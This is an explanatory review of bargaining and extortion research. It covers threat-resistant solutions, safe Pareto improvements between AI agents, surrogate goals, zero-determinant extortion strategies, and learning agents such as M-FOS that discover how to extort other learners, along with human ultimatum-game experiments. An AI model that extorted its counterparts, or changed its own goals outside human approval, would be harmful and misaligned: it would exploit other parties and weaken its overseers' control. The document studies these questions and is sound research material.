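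Diffractor, a pseudonymous forum writer, looked for a solution without this weakness. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes the problem in the CoCo value, a related solution for games in which players can pay each other. The CoCo value's payoffs depend on a contest in which each side tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's, so hurting the opponent counts as much as helping oneself.

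Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, recommends the same payoffs even if the players get buttons that destroy up to a fixed amount of each other's utility. In the simplest case, where one player can act and the other can only pay, Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only solution that meets a short list of conditions, including immunity to threats. There was no comparable proof for general games, and Diffractor thought some conditional threats might still work.

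A reader illustrated a problem with ignoring threats using a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either sell it or throw it away. Throwing it away would only hurt the customer, so she can treat it as a threat, ignore it, and pay a cent. The baker can't recover the $1 he spent on ingredients. If they had negotiated before he baked the loaf, she would have agreed to pay at least $1. What counts as a threat therefore depends on when the bargaining starts. A responder that refuses a low offer is in a similar position to the baker, since it destroys something it could have handed over without losing anything.

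Some games also have several ROSE values, so players can disagree about which to use. Diffractor suggested bargaining over that choice in the same way, and repeating the process until very little was left to argue about. Another reader objected that a stubborn player could still threaten to destroy everything over the small amount still in dispute.

### Safe Pareto improvements

All the proposals so far give each player a standard of fairness. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which limit the damage when standards clash without deciding which is right. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain in a way that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery for it, with each country's odds matching its chance of winning the war.

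In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study players that submit programs able to read each other's code, as in Tennenholtz's setting. Each player picks the best program given its beliefs about the other player's program, but these beliefs may be wrong.

In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for the people they work for. The first time slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both people get nothing. Each assistant expects the other to give way, so each insists on its own person's favourite slot, and the meeting never happens.

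The assistants could avoid this with renegotiation programs. Such a program contains a default program that bargains as the player originally intended, and it works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
2. If the other program does renegotiate, it works out what would happen if both defaults played each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they do what their defaults would have done.

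Here, both assistants could propose the third slot whenever their defaults clash. Each person would then get 1 instead of nothing, and neither assistant would have to soften its original demand.

The players might still disagree about which improvement to make, which brings back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The players have no reason to disagree about the rule, because they could get the same results under a different rule by adjusting their sets.

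A program can also make its set of outcomes depend on the other program. If the set were fixed, adding a modest outcome as a fallback could hurt the player, because the rule might pick it even when the other side would have agreed to something better for the player.

### What renegotiation guarantees

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player using such a program can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. This minimum is 1 for each person in the meeting example and $1 for each player in the demand-or-yield game.

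How much this guarantee helps depends on how much worse conflict is than surrender. In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver who gives way loses 1 and each driver loses 100 in a crash, so a guarantee of losing no more than 1 is valuable. In an ultimatum game that allows every division from $10–$0 to $0–$10, each player's lowest efficient payoff is zero, the same as after a refusal, so the guarantee is worthless. Under some beliefs, the players never do better than the guaranteed amounts, so the result can't be strengthened without further assumptions.

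The guarantee resists exploitation for much the same reason as Yudkowsky's step-downs. When two players would otherwise end up with less than their guaranteed minimums, each adds to its set only outcomes that give the other no more than the other's minimum. An opponent therefore can't use the guarantee to get more than it would have got by conceding everything.

This argument relies on strong assumptions. The players submit their programs independently, know each other's payoffs, and can read each other's code exactly. They are also certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. A player that adds these fallback outcomes to its set expects the opponent either to change nothing or to add similar ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues think an opponent would have no reason to do anything else, but they leave open which plausible conditions would violate this assumption. The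 result also assumes that players choose the safer programs when they expect to do equally well either way, because they only weakly prefer them.

Finding a safe improvement can also be hard. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study how hard it is to decide whether one exists, looking at three settings. They found efficient algorithms for some cases but showed that others are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

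### The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between AI systems, held a workshop on these methods in February 2026 and published a research agenda in April, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. DiGiovanni argues in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that safe improvements are unusually robust because agents can benefit without agreeing on a fair deal. The agents also don't need to change their demands, so the improvements don't by themselves make conflict more likely or either side easier to exploit.

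One of his examples is a surrogate goal. An agent designs its successor to care about a new, harmless thing slightly more than about its real goal. Someone who wants to threaten the successor will then threaten the new thing, and carrying out the threat doesn't damage what the agent originally cared about. The successor gives in no more readily than before.

However, an agent that expects a safety net may demand more in the first place, as people with insurance may take more risks. Its counterpart will then refuse to take part. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might prevent this:

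- Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would if its counterpart refused to take part in the safe improvement.
- Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that its counterpart would refuse.

An agent can satisfy one condition without the other. It might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, even though it would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that there would be no safety net. DiGiovanni considers it an open question which condition counterparts would insist on.

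He also acknowledges a flaw in the 2025 paper's method, which he thinks needs reworking. Its programs offer the fallback outcome unconditionally, which gives opponents a reason to bargain harder. A program could remove this incentive by offering the fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder against it. The agenda also includes testing whether the results hold when one agent commits before the other, since that could change the incentives.

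DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers could accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, developers might forbid a system to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would block safe improvements. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how he would begin.

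One reader doubted that intelligent agents would need any of this, because they could follow Samin's rule instead. The reply was that an opponent may have committed itself before learning of that rule. The same difficulty came up in the debate about commitment races.

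## Extorting an opponent who learns

A proposer that bargains only once has to predict what the responder will accept. When two players bargain repeatedly, one can instead commit to a strategy that rewards its opponent for giving in, and let the opponent learn this by trial and error.

Press and Dyson (2012) showed that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent. In a round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The game continues indefinitely, and a player's score is their average payoff per round.

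A player can guarantee itself a score of 1 by always defecting, so anything above 1 is a gain from dealing with the other player. Press and Dyson found that one player, X, can make its own gain a fixed multiple of the gain of its opponent, Y:

s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1).

Here s_X and s_Y are the two scores, and χ (chi) is the extortion factor, which X can set to 1 or higher. If χ is 3, X gains three points for every point Y gains, whatever Y does. If χ is 1, the scores are equal. One strategy with χ = 1 is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

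### A strategy that takes three quarters of the gains

X only has to remember the previous round. Its strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. For χ = 3, Press and Dyson give 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. The table lists them all in twenty-sixths.

| Last round | X's chance of cooperating next | Change in X's cooperation | X's gain | Y's gain | X's gain minus 3 × Y's gain |
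|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Only Y defected | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Only X defected | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against an opponent that always cooperates, X cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven. X then scores about 3.73, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, and the opponent scores about 1.91. If the opponent tosses a coin each round, X scores 2.56 and the opponent 1.52. If the opponent always defects, both score 1. In every case X's gain over 1 is three times the opponent's.

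### Why the opponent can't change the ratio

Press and Dyson prove this by writing the scores as determinants with one column that depends only on X's strategy. X can choose a strategy that makes the determinant zero, so they call such strategies zero-determinant strategies.

The table shows this more quickly. Its third column is X's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. X's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so these changes must average zero over a long game. Each change is exactly 1/26 of the number in the last column, so that column must also average zero. X's average gain is therefore three times Y's.

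Y's behaviour determines how often each row occurs, but the changes cancel out whatever Y does. Press and Dyson prove separately that this holds even if Y remembers a thousand rounds and even if Y switches strategy on every move.

X can also use a strategy of this kind to hold Y's score at any number from 1 to 3, but it can't fix its own. Press discovered this by accident. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the paper, he recalls that his search program kept crashing because he had assumed that each player's strategy always affects its own score. He showed Dyson what he had found, and Dyson sent him the general formula a day later.

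There is a limit to how much X can profitably demand. As χ grows, X's best possible score approaches 4.33, but Y's approaches 1, which leaves Y with almost no reason to cooperate.

### Why a learner gives in

Press and Dyson call an opponent "evolutionary" if it adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering that X might change strategy too. Suppose such an opponent starts by always defecting, so both players score 1, and then tries cooperating once.

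In that round the opponent gets 0 instead of 1. X then cooperates with probability 7/26. If X cooperates and the opponent has gone back to defecting, X keeps cooperating with probability 1/2 each round, so its cooperation lasts two rounds on average. In each of those rounds the opponent gets 5 instead of 1. The opponent therefore loses one point by experimenting and gains an average of 7/26 × 2 × 4, or about 2.15 points. An opponent that notices this will cooperate more often, and X will gain three times as much from it as the opponent does.

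Press and Dyson simulated ten learners that improved their own scores in small steps against an extorter with χ = 5. In all ten runs, the extorter ended with its maximum score of 3.94 and the learner with 1.59, and the extorter didn't need to watch the learner to get this result. They didn't prove that every learner ends up with these scores, but a much larger number of runs ended the same way.

### Refusing turns it back into an ultimatum game

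An opponent with what Press and Dyson call a theory of mind will realise that X chose the factor of 3 and could choose another. It can defect in every round, which leaves both players with a payoff of 1, in the hope that X will lower the factor. Press and Dyson conclude that the repeated game has become an ultimatum game. X proposes to keep three quarters of the gains, and the opponent accepts by cooperating or refuses by defecting.

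An offer of $1 out of $10 corresponds to χ = 9. The match is imperfect because extortion also shrinks the total. Together, the players gain four points from mutual cooperation, but under extortion they gain at most 3.64 when χ is 3 and 3.45 when χ is 9.

Refusing can help the opponent only if X still adjusts its strategy in response. If X has fixed its strategy, it will make the same demand whatever the opponent does, so the opponent only loses by refusing.

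The opponent could also refuse part of the time, as in calibrated refusal. X gets 3 per round from mutual cooperation, so extortion leaves X worse off if the opponent defects often enough to keep X's score below 3. When χ is 3, this also keeps the opponent's own score below 1.67, compared with the 1.91 it could get by giving in completely.

Tit-for-tat refuses extortion without modelling its opponent. Shulman (2012) points out in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that tit-for-tat and an extorter end up defecting against each other, just as if tit-for-tat had rejected the ultimatum. If the extorter switches to a fairer strategy, tit-for-tat resumes cooperating as soon as the extorter does.

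Other players would first have to notice the extortion, which is less obvious than a low offer because the extorter often cooperates. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2019) describes a test that uses only the record of play to estimate a player's four probabilities of cooperating and measure how close they are to those of an extortionate strategy. The paper applies the test in a tournament of 204 strategies.

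Press thinks two players who both understand these strategies can agree to hold each other's scores at 3. Neither can then raise its own score by cheating. A player whose score drops knows the other has broken the agreement, and can lower the other's score by the same amount for the same length of time.

### Extorters in a population

Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected in the same discussion that Press and Dyson's "evolutionary" opponent adapts but doesn't evolve. Evolution happens to populations, in which a successful strategy becomes common and increasingly meets copies of itself. If two extorters each insist on gaining more than the other, neither gains anything and both score 1.

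In a population where some players extort with χ = 3 and the rest always cooperate, a cooperator scores 1.91 against an extorter and 3 against another cooperator. An extorter scores 3.73 against a cooperator but only 1 against another extorter. Extorters therefore do better on average only while they make up less than four ninths of the population. This is a favourable case for them, because the cooperators never retaliate.

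In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) tested a strategy that holds its opponent's score at 2. They tested it mainly against Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Pavlov loses every match against this strategy, 2 to about 2.45. But two Pavlov players cooperate and score 3 each, while two copies of the other strategy hold each other to 2. Pavlov therefore took over the population in their calculations even when it started as a tenth of the population, and simulations with 1,024 agents gave similar results.

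Adami and Hintze found an exception for players that can recognise their own kind, cooperate with each other and use the coercive strategy only on outsiders. Against opponents that always defect, these players take over if they start as more than 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived, because outsiders can evolve to imitate the mark the group uses to recognise its members.

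Extortion also did badly in a computer tournament that Stewart and Plotkin ran among about 20 strategies (*Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2012). According to Shulman, an extorter with χ = 2 came second in matches won and second to last in total points. The strategy that always defects won the most matches and scored the fewest points. Stewart and Plotkin also entered a "generous" zero-determinant strategy. When the scores fall short of 3, a generous player takes the larger share of the shortfall. Theirs scored slightly more than a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which outscored the ordinary version.

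A later paper, *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), reports that generous strategies replace extortionate ones in large evolving populations. This doesn't contradict Press and Dyson's result, which concerns a single pair of players. An extorter still outscores any one opponent that learns, but it may leave fewer successors in a population.

### People facing extorting programs

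In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested whether people give in to extortion as the theory predicts. Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous. The students didn't know how long the game would last, or whether their opponent was a person or a program.

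The strongly extortionate program used a factor of 3 and the mildly extortionate one a factor of 1.5. The generous programs bore most of any shortfall from mutual cooperation, so the student did better than the program. Against any of the four programs, a student could expect to earn the most by cooperating in every round.

Each extortionate program outscored every student it played, but overall the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. The strongly extortionate program averaged 19.2 cents per round, and its opponents averaged about 13 cents, based on their total earnings. The strongly generous program averaged 23.7 cents, and its opponents about 28.

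Extortion earned less because the students withheld cooperation. They cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extorters and 67.7% against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extorters never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs. Cooperating in 10% fewer rounds cost a student 1.1 cents per round and the strong extorter 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues regard withholding cooperation as a form of costly punishment, similar to refusing a low offer.

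Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against extorters it rose only from about 30% to 40%, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. The students may have had too little time to learn that cooperating would earn them more, but Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as hard to work out and offered similar rewards. More than half of the participants said that concern for equality had affected their decisions. Many just responded in kind, so they could resist extortion without recognising it. Participants cooperated 81% of the time if their opponent had cooperated in the previous round and 22% of the time if it hadn't.

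A later experiment, reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, got the opposite result under different conditions. The extortionate program earned more than the generous one when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once people had time to learn, they cooperated about equally with both programs, and more than half of the extorters averaged more than mutual cooperation would have paid. This fits Press and Dyson's account quite well, because a longer game gives people time to learn, and someone who knows the opponent is a program has less reason to think that refusing will change its behaviour.

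People also try to extort each other. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that they succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempts made cooperation break down.

Extortion also works better when the extorter has power over the opponent. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace their partner. The 13 who used this power to extort averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the 16 who didn't, and the extorters' partners averaged 16.1. Refusing is riskier for a partner who can be replaced than for a responder in the ultimatum game, where the proposer can't switch to someone else.

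### Programs that learn to extort

Press and Dyson worked out their strategies mathematically. Machine learning researchers have since built agents that learn to steer how an opponent learns, a technique called opponent shaping. LOLA, an early method from 2018, calculates how an agent's choices will affect the opponent's next learning step. Agents using LOLA learned to play tit-for-tat against each other. But the method needs access to the opponent's learning algorithm, looks only a few steps ahead, and assumes that the opponent isn't trying to shape the agent in return.

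*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS to remove these limits. M-FOS treats each repeated game as a single move in a larger game. After each repeated game, the opponent adjusts its strategy slightly and M-FOS chooses a new strategy for the next one. M-FOS is trained to maximize its total payoff over 100 such games, so it can accept a lower payoff now if this moves the opponent toward a strategy that is more profitable for M-FOS.

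Each player received −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received −3. The simplest opponents were naive learners, which adjust their strategies as if the other player's would stay the same. M-FOS scored better than −1 against both naive learners and LOLA.

The naive learner scored below −2, the score it could have guaranteed by always defecting. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* explains that the learner adjusted too slowly to keep up with M-FOS's changes.

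To rule out slow learning as the whole explanation, the researchers let an opponent see M-FOS's next strategy and gave it enough time to find a nearly optimal reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. If this opponent always cooperated, M-FOS must have defected in 29% of rounds, and the opponent would have averaged about −1.58. M-FOS's gain over mutual defection would then be about three times the opponent's, close to the factor in Press and Dyson's example.

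*AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that M-FOS discovered extortion with no prior knowledge of the strategy. It defected when its opponent defected, and usually cooperated when its opponent cooperated. Lu and colleagues believe M-FOS was the first method to learn extortion.

Two M-FOS agents cooperate with each other if they train first against naive learners and then increasingly against other M-FOS agents. M-FOS extorts weaker learners when its reward is its own payoff, but leads them to full cooperation when its reward is the average of both players' payoffs.

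According to an article from the Cooperative AI Foundation, people sometimes resist extortion by accepting a loss to make the extorter relent, but none of the artificial opponents did this, except possibly M-FOS when playing itself. The article suggests training learners against M-FOS, or enabling them to detect extortion and refuse to play on. It also warns that if protection requires increasingly sophisticated learning, those who can afford the most computing power will be the best protected.

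### When both sides can shape each other

An agent can also adapt during a game by responding to what has happened so far, without any change to its underlying program. This is called in-context learning, and large language models do it too. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether in-context learning leaves an agent open to extortion.

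They used small neural networks that read the history of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma and chose the next move. Mutual cooperation paid 1 each and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector got 2 and its victim lost 1. The experiment had three stages:

1. Weis and colleagues trained an agent against many simple opponents with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. It learned to work out which kind it was facing and to switch to the best reply within the game.
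2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
3. They then let two of these extorters play and continue learning. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within the game, further training reinforced the change, and they ended up cooperating.

The fixed extorters that Adami and Hintze describe end up defecting against each other when they meet. Here, however, each extorter could still adapt, so each could extract some cooperation from the other, but neither could keep an unequal share.

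The three stages can happen together. Weis and colleagues also trained agents that played half their games against the simple opponents and half against another learning agent, without telling them which was which. These agents learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the simple opponents, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents ended up defecting against each other. Weis and colleagues infer that cooperation depended on the agents having to work out their opponent's strategy during the game. Because both agents could adapt, each was vulnerable to extortion by the other, and this mutual extortion pushed them towards cooperation.

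Mutual extortion led to cooperation less reliably under a more standard training method. The third stage began the same way, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting conditions. Weis and colleagues think large AI models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since these models also adapt in context and train on varied data. The agents in their study were far smaller and played only this one game, always against an opponent with the same payoffs and the same right to move.

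## Evidence from people, evolutionary models and language models

Responders have regularly refused low offers since the first ultimatum experiment, by Güth and colleagues in 1982. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) reports that in the first two decades of experiments, most proposers offered 40–50% of the money and about half of all responders refused offers below 30%. A proposer that knows how often responders refuse can work out whether low offers earn more than higher ones.

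### What a low offer earns

Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, measured how often people accept each offer from $1 to $5 out of $10. They showed 20 offers, four of each size, to 306 students at a Californian university and told them that the offers came from 20 earlier participants. They promised to pay some of the students, chosen at random, according to their answers.

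The last column of the table shows how often responders would have to accept each offer for it to earn the proposer as much as an even split.

| Offer | Accepted | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Acceptance needed to match an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | $4.80 | – |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | $3.16 | 80% |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | $1.35 | 69% |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | $0.54 | 60% |
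| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | $0.20 | 53% |

Because many of these students refused very low offers, a proposer who offered $1 to one of them at random would earn, on average, less than half as much as one who offered $5. An offer of $4 would earn almost the same as an even split, and the six-cent difference is too small to mean much in a sample of this size.

The students refused $1 offers more often than they needed to. They accepted only 20% of them, whereas a responder using calibrated refusal accepts about 55% and still makes the offer unprofitable for the proposer.

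These rates depend on how the experimenter presents the offers. In another study by Calvillo and Burgeno, 184 other students each answered a single offer of $2, and 54.3% accepted, twice the rate in the table. At that rate, the proposer would expect about $4.35, slightly less than from an even split. The students who answered 20 offers saw the low ones mixed in with fair ones, which may have made the low ones look worse.

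The rates also vary between societies. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) report in *Evolution and the ultimatum game* that the offer that earned proposers the most was high among students at Emory University and people in rural Missouri, compared with 13 populations outside the industrialised West. A proposer who used the Californian figures elsewhere might therefore offer more than necessary.

### What prediction would add

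The table describes a proposer who knows only the average acceptance rates. A 20% acceptance rate for $1 could mean that each student accepts it a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of the students always accept it. In the second case, a proposer who can tell the students apart could offer $1 only to those who always accept it.

The second explanation is much closer to the truth. On average, the students accepted 20% of the $1 offers, and the standard deviation of their individual acceptance rates was 0.38. The highest possible standard deviation with that average is 0.40, which would require every student to accept either all four $1 offers or none. Most students therefore seem to have given the same answer to every $1 offer, although they were less consistent about $3.

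If we approximate each student as having a fixed minimum, the acceptance rates imply that 20% would accept $1, 7% have a minimum of $2, 18% of $3, 34% of $4 and 17% of $5, while 4% refuse even $5. A proposer who knew each person's minimum and offered exactly that would earn an average of $6.51 instead of $4.80. The responders' average would fall from $4.80 to $3.09.

All of this loss falls on people who would accept less than $5. Those who insist on $5 get it either way, while those who would take $1 drop from $5 to $1. As long as proposers can't tell the two groups apart, people who refuse low offers protect those who would accept them.

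Calvillo and Burgeno looked for a trait that would distinguish them. They gave the students puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the student has to work out the price of the ball. (It is five cents, not ten.) Students who solved more of these puzzles accepted more offers, but the correlation was only 0.14, so the scores account for about 2% of the variation and would be of little use to a proposer deciding what to offer one particular person.

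Whether people accept an unfair offer may depend more on their circumstances than on who they are. Calvillo and Burgeno cite experiments in which people refused unfair offers more often when they were short of time, short of sleep or drunk, and accepted them more often after a ten-minute delay. A proposer might therefore get a low offer accepted by making the responder wait. These experiments suggest that people refuse on impulse and accept on reflection, but other evidence suggests the opposite. When researchers used magnetic stimulation to disrupt a part of the brain thought to restrain selfish impulses, people accepted more unfair offers.

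An angry impulse to refuse can work as a commitment, as pride does for Schwarz's CDT agent that resists blackmail.

### The same offer with different alternatives

One account of refusal is that people dislike getting less than others. Fehr and Schmidt proposed an influential version in 1999. When a responder is offered x dollars and x is less than 5, accepting is worth

x − α(10 − 2x),

where 10 − 2x is how much more the proposer gets and α measures how much the responder minds. Refusing is worth zero, so the responder accepts if x is at least 10α/(1 + 2α). With α equal to 2/3, for example, the lowest acceptable amount is about $2.86, so the responder refuses $2 and accepts $3.

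In this model, the responder's answer depends only on how much money each player would get. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested this by keeping an offer the same and changing what else the proposer could have offered. Responders refused an unequal split more often when the proposer could have offered an equal one than when the only alternative was more unequal still. Falk and colleagues conclude that a dislike of unequal outcomes can't fully explain refusals.

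The result fits two other explanations. People may refuse in order to punish a proposer for choosing to treat them badly, and a proposer with no alternative made no such choice. Or refusal may be a policy that exists because it leads proposers to offer more, which can't work on a proposer who is unable to do so. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because anger at people who could have offered more is one way of carrying out such a policy.

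Blount found in 1995 that responders rejected unequal splits less often when a computer had generated them than when the other player had proposed them. This resembles Arbital's advice not to treat a poor harvest as an unfair offer.

A 2009 experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues is harder to explain. Responders could refuse only their own share, and the proposer kept the rest either way. Some people still refused. This made the outcome more unequal, so a dislike of inequality doesn't explain their choice. Refusing also didn't punish the proposer or give future proposers a reason to offer more. The anger that makes refusal credible in the ordinary game may persist even when refusing is useless.

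A 1996 experiment by Kagel, Kim and Moser makes another suggestion less likely, that responders are upholding a norm that benefits their group. The players divided chips that were worth three times as much to one of them as to the other. If the norm were to make the group as rich as possible, proposers should have given away more chips when the chips were worth more to the responder. They gave away fewer, as one would expect if they were trying to equalise the money, since a quarter of the chips is enough for an even split when chips are worth three times as much to the responder.

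### When proposers can see what a responder has refused

In most experiments, proposers know nothing about the responder they face, so refusing a low offer costs the responder money and can't bring a better one. These experiments therefore measure the cost of a commitment to refuse low offers, but not its benefit.

Fehr and Fischbacher reported an exception in 2003. In one version of their game, proposers could see which of other people's offers the responder had accepted or refused. Responders demanded more than when their record was hidden, as the theory of visible commitment predicts.

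Some responders refused low offers even when nobody would find out, so their refusals were presumably sincere. Others seem to have raised their demands only because later proposers would see them. A proposer looking at a record of refusals therefore can't be sure which kind of responder it is facing. Pretending to be a sincere refuser is worthwhile only if there are enough real ones for proposers to take the record seriously.

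People can sometimes identify a refuser without any record of their past play. Van Leeuwen and colleagues showed people photographs of responders, taken before the responders had played a small version of the ultimatum game. The viewers did better than chance at guessing who had refused an unfair offer, but their accuracy may fall short of the 56% needed for refusal to be profitable in the two-offer game.

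In 2004, Ellingsen and Johannesson studied a game in which the possibility of refusal can benefit both players. An investor has 60 kronor and may keep or invest the money. If she invests, it becomes 100 kronor, and the other player proposes how to divide it. The investor then accepts the division or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing.

If both players care only about money, the investor will accept any positive amount once she has invested. The other player therefore offers her almost nothing. She foresees this and keeps her 60 kronor, so they never create the extra 40. If she could believably threaten to refuse anything below, say, 70, she would get 70 and the other player 30, leaving both better off than if she hadn't invested.

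When Ellingsen and Johannesson let investors threaten to refuse low offers, the offers rose and more people invested. Investment rose further when the other player could promise a good division. Players kept their promises, although breaking them would have earned them more.

A reputation for refusing low offers can also hurt a responder. A proposer who can choose between a responder who accepts $1 and one who insists on $5 will choose the first, and the second won't get to play. In the investment game, by contrast, a reputation for keeping promises helps the player who divides the money, because investors prefer such partners.

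### How refusal could spread through a population

People don't calculate their refusals from a decision theory, so some researchers have asked whether evolution could produce them. In the best-known model, by Nowak and colleagues, players sometimes propose and sometimes respond, and those who earn more leave more offspring. The model can also represent people imitating those who do well.

In a simplified version, there are only two possible offers. Suppose these are $4 and $1, and consider three types of player:

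- Low players offer $1 and accept anything.
- Soft players offer $4 and accept anything.
- Fair players offer $4 and refuse $1.

If proposers know nothing about responders, low players eventually take over. Fair players can persist for a while, but when everyone offers $4, soft players earn exactly as much as fair ones, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once there are enough soft players, low players can enter the population and profit by offering them $1.

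Now suppose proposers sometimes find out that a responder would accept $1, and those who usually offer $4 then offer less. If this lowers the average offer to a soft player from $4 to $3, soft players earn less than fair ones, who still get $4. Soft players then no longer accumulate by chance, which had allowed low players to spread.

Which type takes over now depends on the starting mix. If the population contains only low and fair players, low players take over only if they start as more than 70% of it. Nowak and colleagues also show that in this case random disturbances favour the fair players in the long run.

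In the full model, a player can have any offer and any minimum. A proposer makes its usual offer or the lowest offer it knows the responder has accepted, whichever is lower. Occasionally it offers slightly less to test whether the responder will accept. In simulations with 100 players, offers and minimums both stayed close to zero when nobody learned about other people's deals. The more players learned of each accepted offer, the closer both came to half of the money.

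The model's key assumption is that proposers can learn what a responder has accepted. But the even split also depends on a second condition. Nowak and colleagues don't let players demand more as responders than they would keep as proposers. A player who offers $4, for instance, keeps $6 and so can't have a minimum above $6.

Under this restriction, a population in which everyone has the same minimum can make deals only if that minimum is $5 or less. If everyone's minimum were $7, a proposer would have to offer at least $7 to make a deal and would keep at most $3, but the restriction forbids a player who keeps $3 from demanding $7.

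Nowak and colleagues acknowledge in a note that, without the restriction, fully informed proposers end up offering almost everything. The same thing happens when a CDT proposer simulates an updateless responder and offers it $9. The model therefore explains why responders refuse low offers, but it relies largely on an assumption to explain why they don't demand more than half.

### Mistakes or commitment

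Two rival models, by Gale and colleagues in 1995 and Rand and colleagues in 2013, do not rely on information about responders. They treat refusals as mistakes that evolution is slow to remove because responders lose little by them. A responder who refuses $1 loses only $1, while a proposer who offers $1 to someone who would have accepted $2 loses the $8 they could have kept. Proposers therefore do better by offering a little more than the minimum to reduce the risk of refusal.

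Akdeniz and van Veelen found that most of the generosity in these models comes instead from how the models generate new strategies. Both assume that new strategies appear at random across the whole range from nothing to everything, so on average a new strategy offers and demands half of the money. When evolution has pushed the population towards low offers, nearly every new strategy pushes offers back up.

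To reduce this bias, Akdeniz and van Veelen let each new strategy differ only slightly from the one it came from, which lowered both the average offer and the average minimum responders would accept. They could still match the averages in human experiments by making evolution depend less on earnings, but offers and minimums then drifted almost independently, so the average offer was often below the average minimum. In real populations, offers are related to what responders will accept.

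The distribution of people's minimums is stronger evidence against these models. If refusing never brings a benefit, the most common minimum should be zero, and each higher minimum should be rarer than the one below it. In experiments that asked people for their minimums, Akdeniz and van Veelen found more minimums between 25% and 50% of the money than below 25%. The Californian students' acceptance rates suggest the same pattern, since the largest group seems to have a minimum of $4.

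They also considered whether responders might simply be selfish people who make errors. A common model of such errors gives the probability of accepting an offer of x as

e^(λx) / (e^(λx) + 1),

where a higher λ means fewer errors. For any positive offer, this is above one half, because even a confused money-maximiser should accept more often than not. In pooled data from earlier experiments, however, people refused a range of low offers more often than they accepted them.

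Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that a successful evolutionary model must include some way for refusers to benefit. Commitment is one candidate, if proposers can find out how little a responder will accept. They generalize the model by Nowak and colleagues by relaxing its limits on the players' strategies, and their version includes the case without commitment as a special case.

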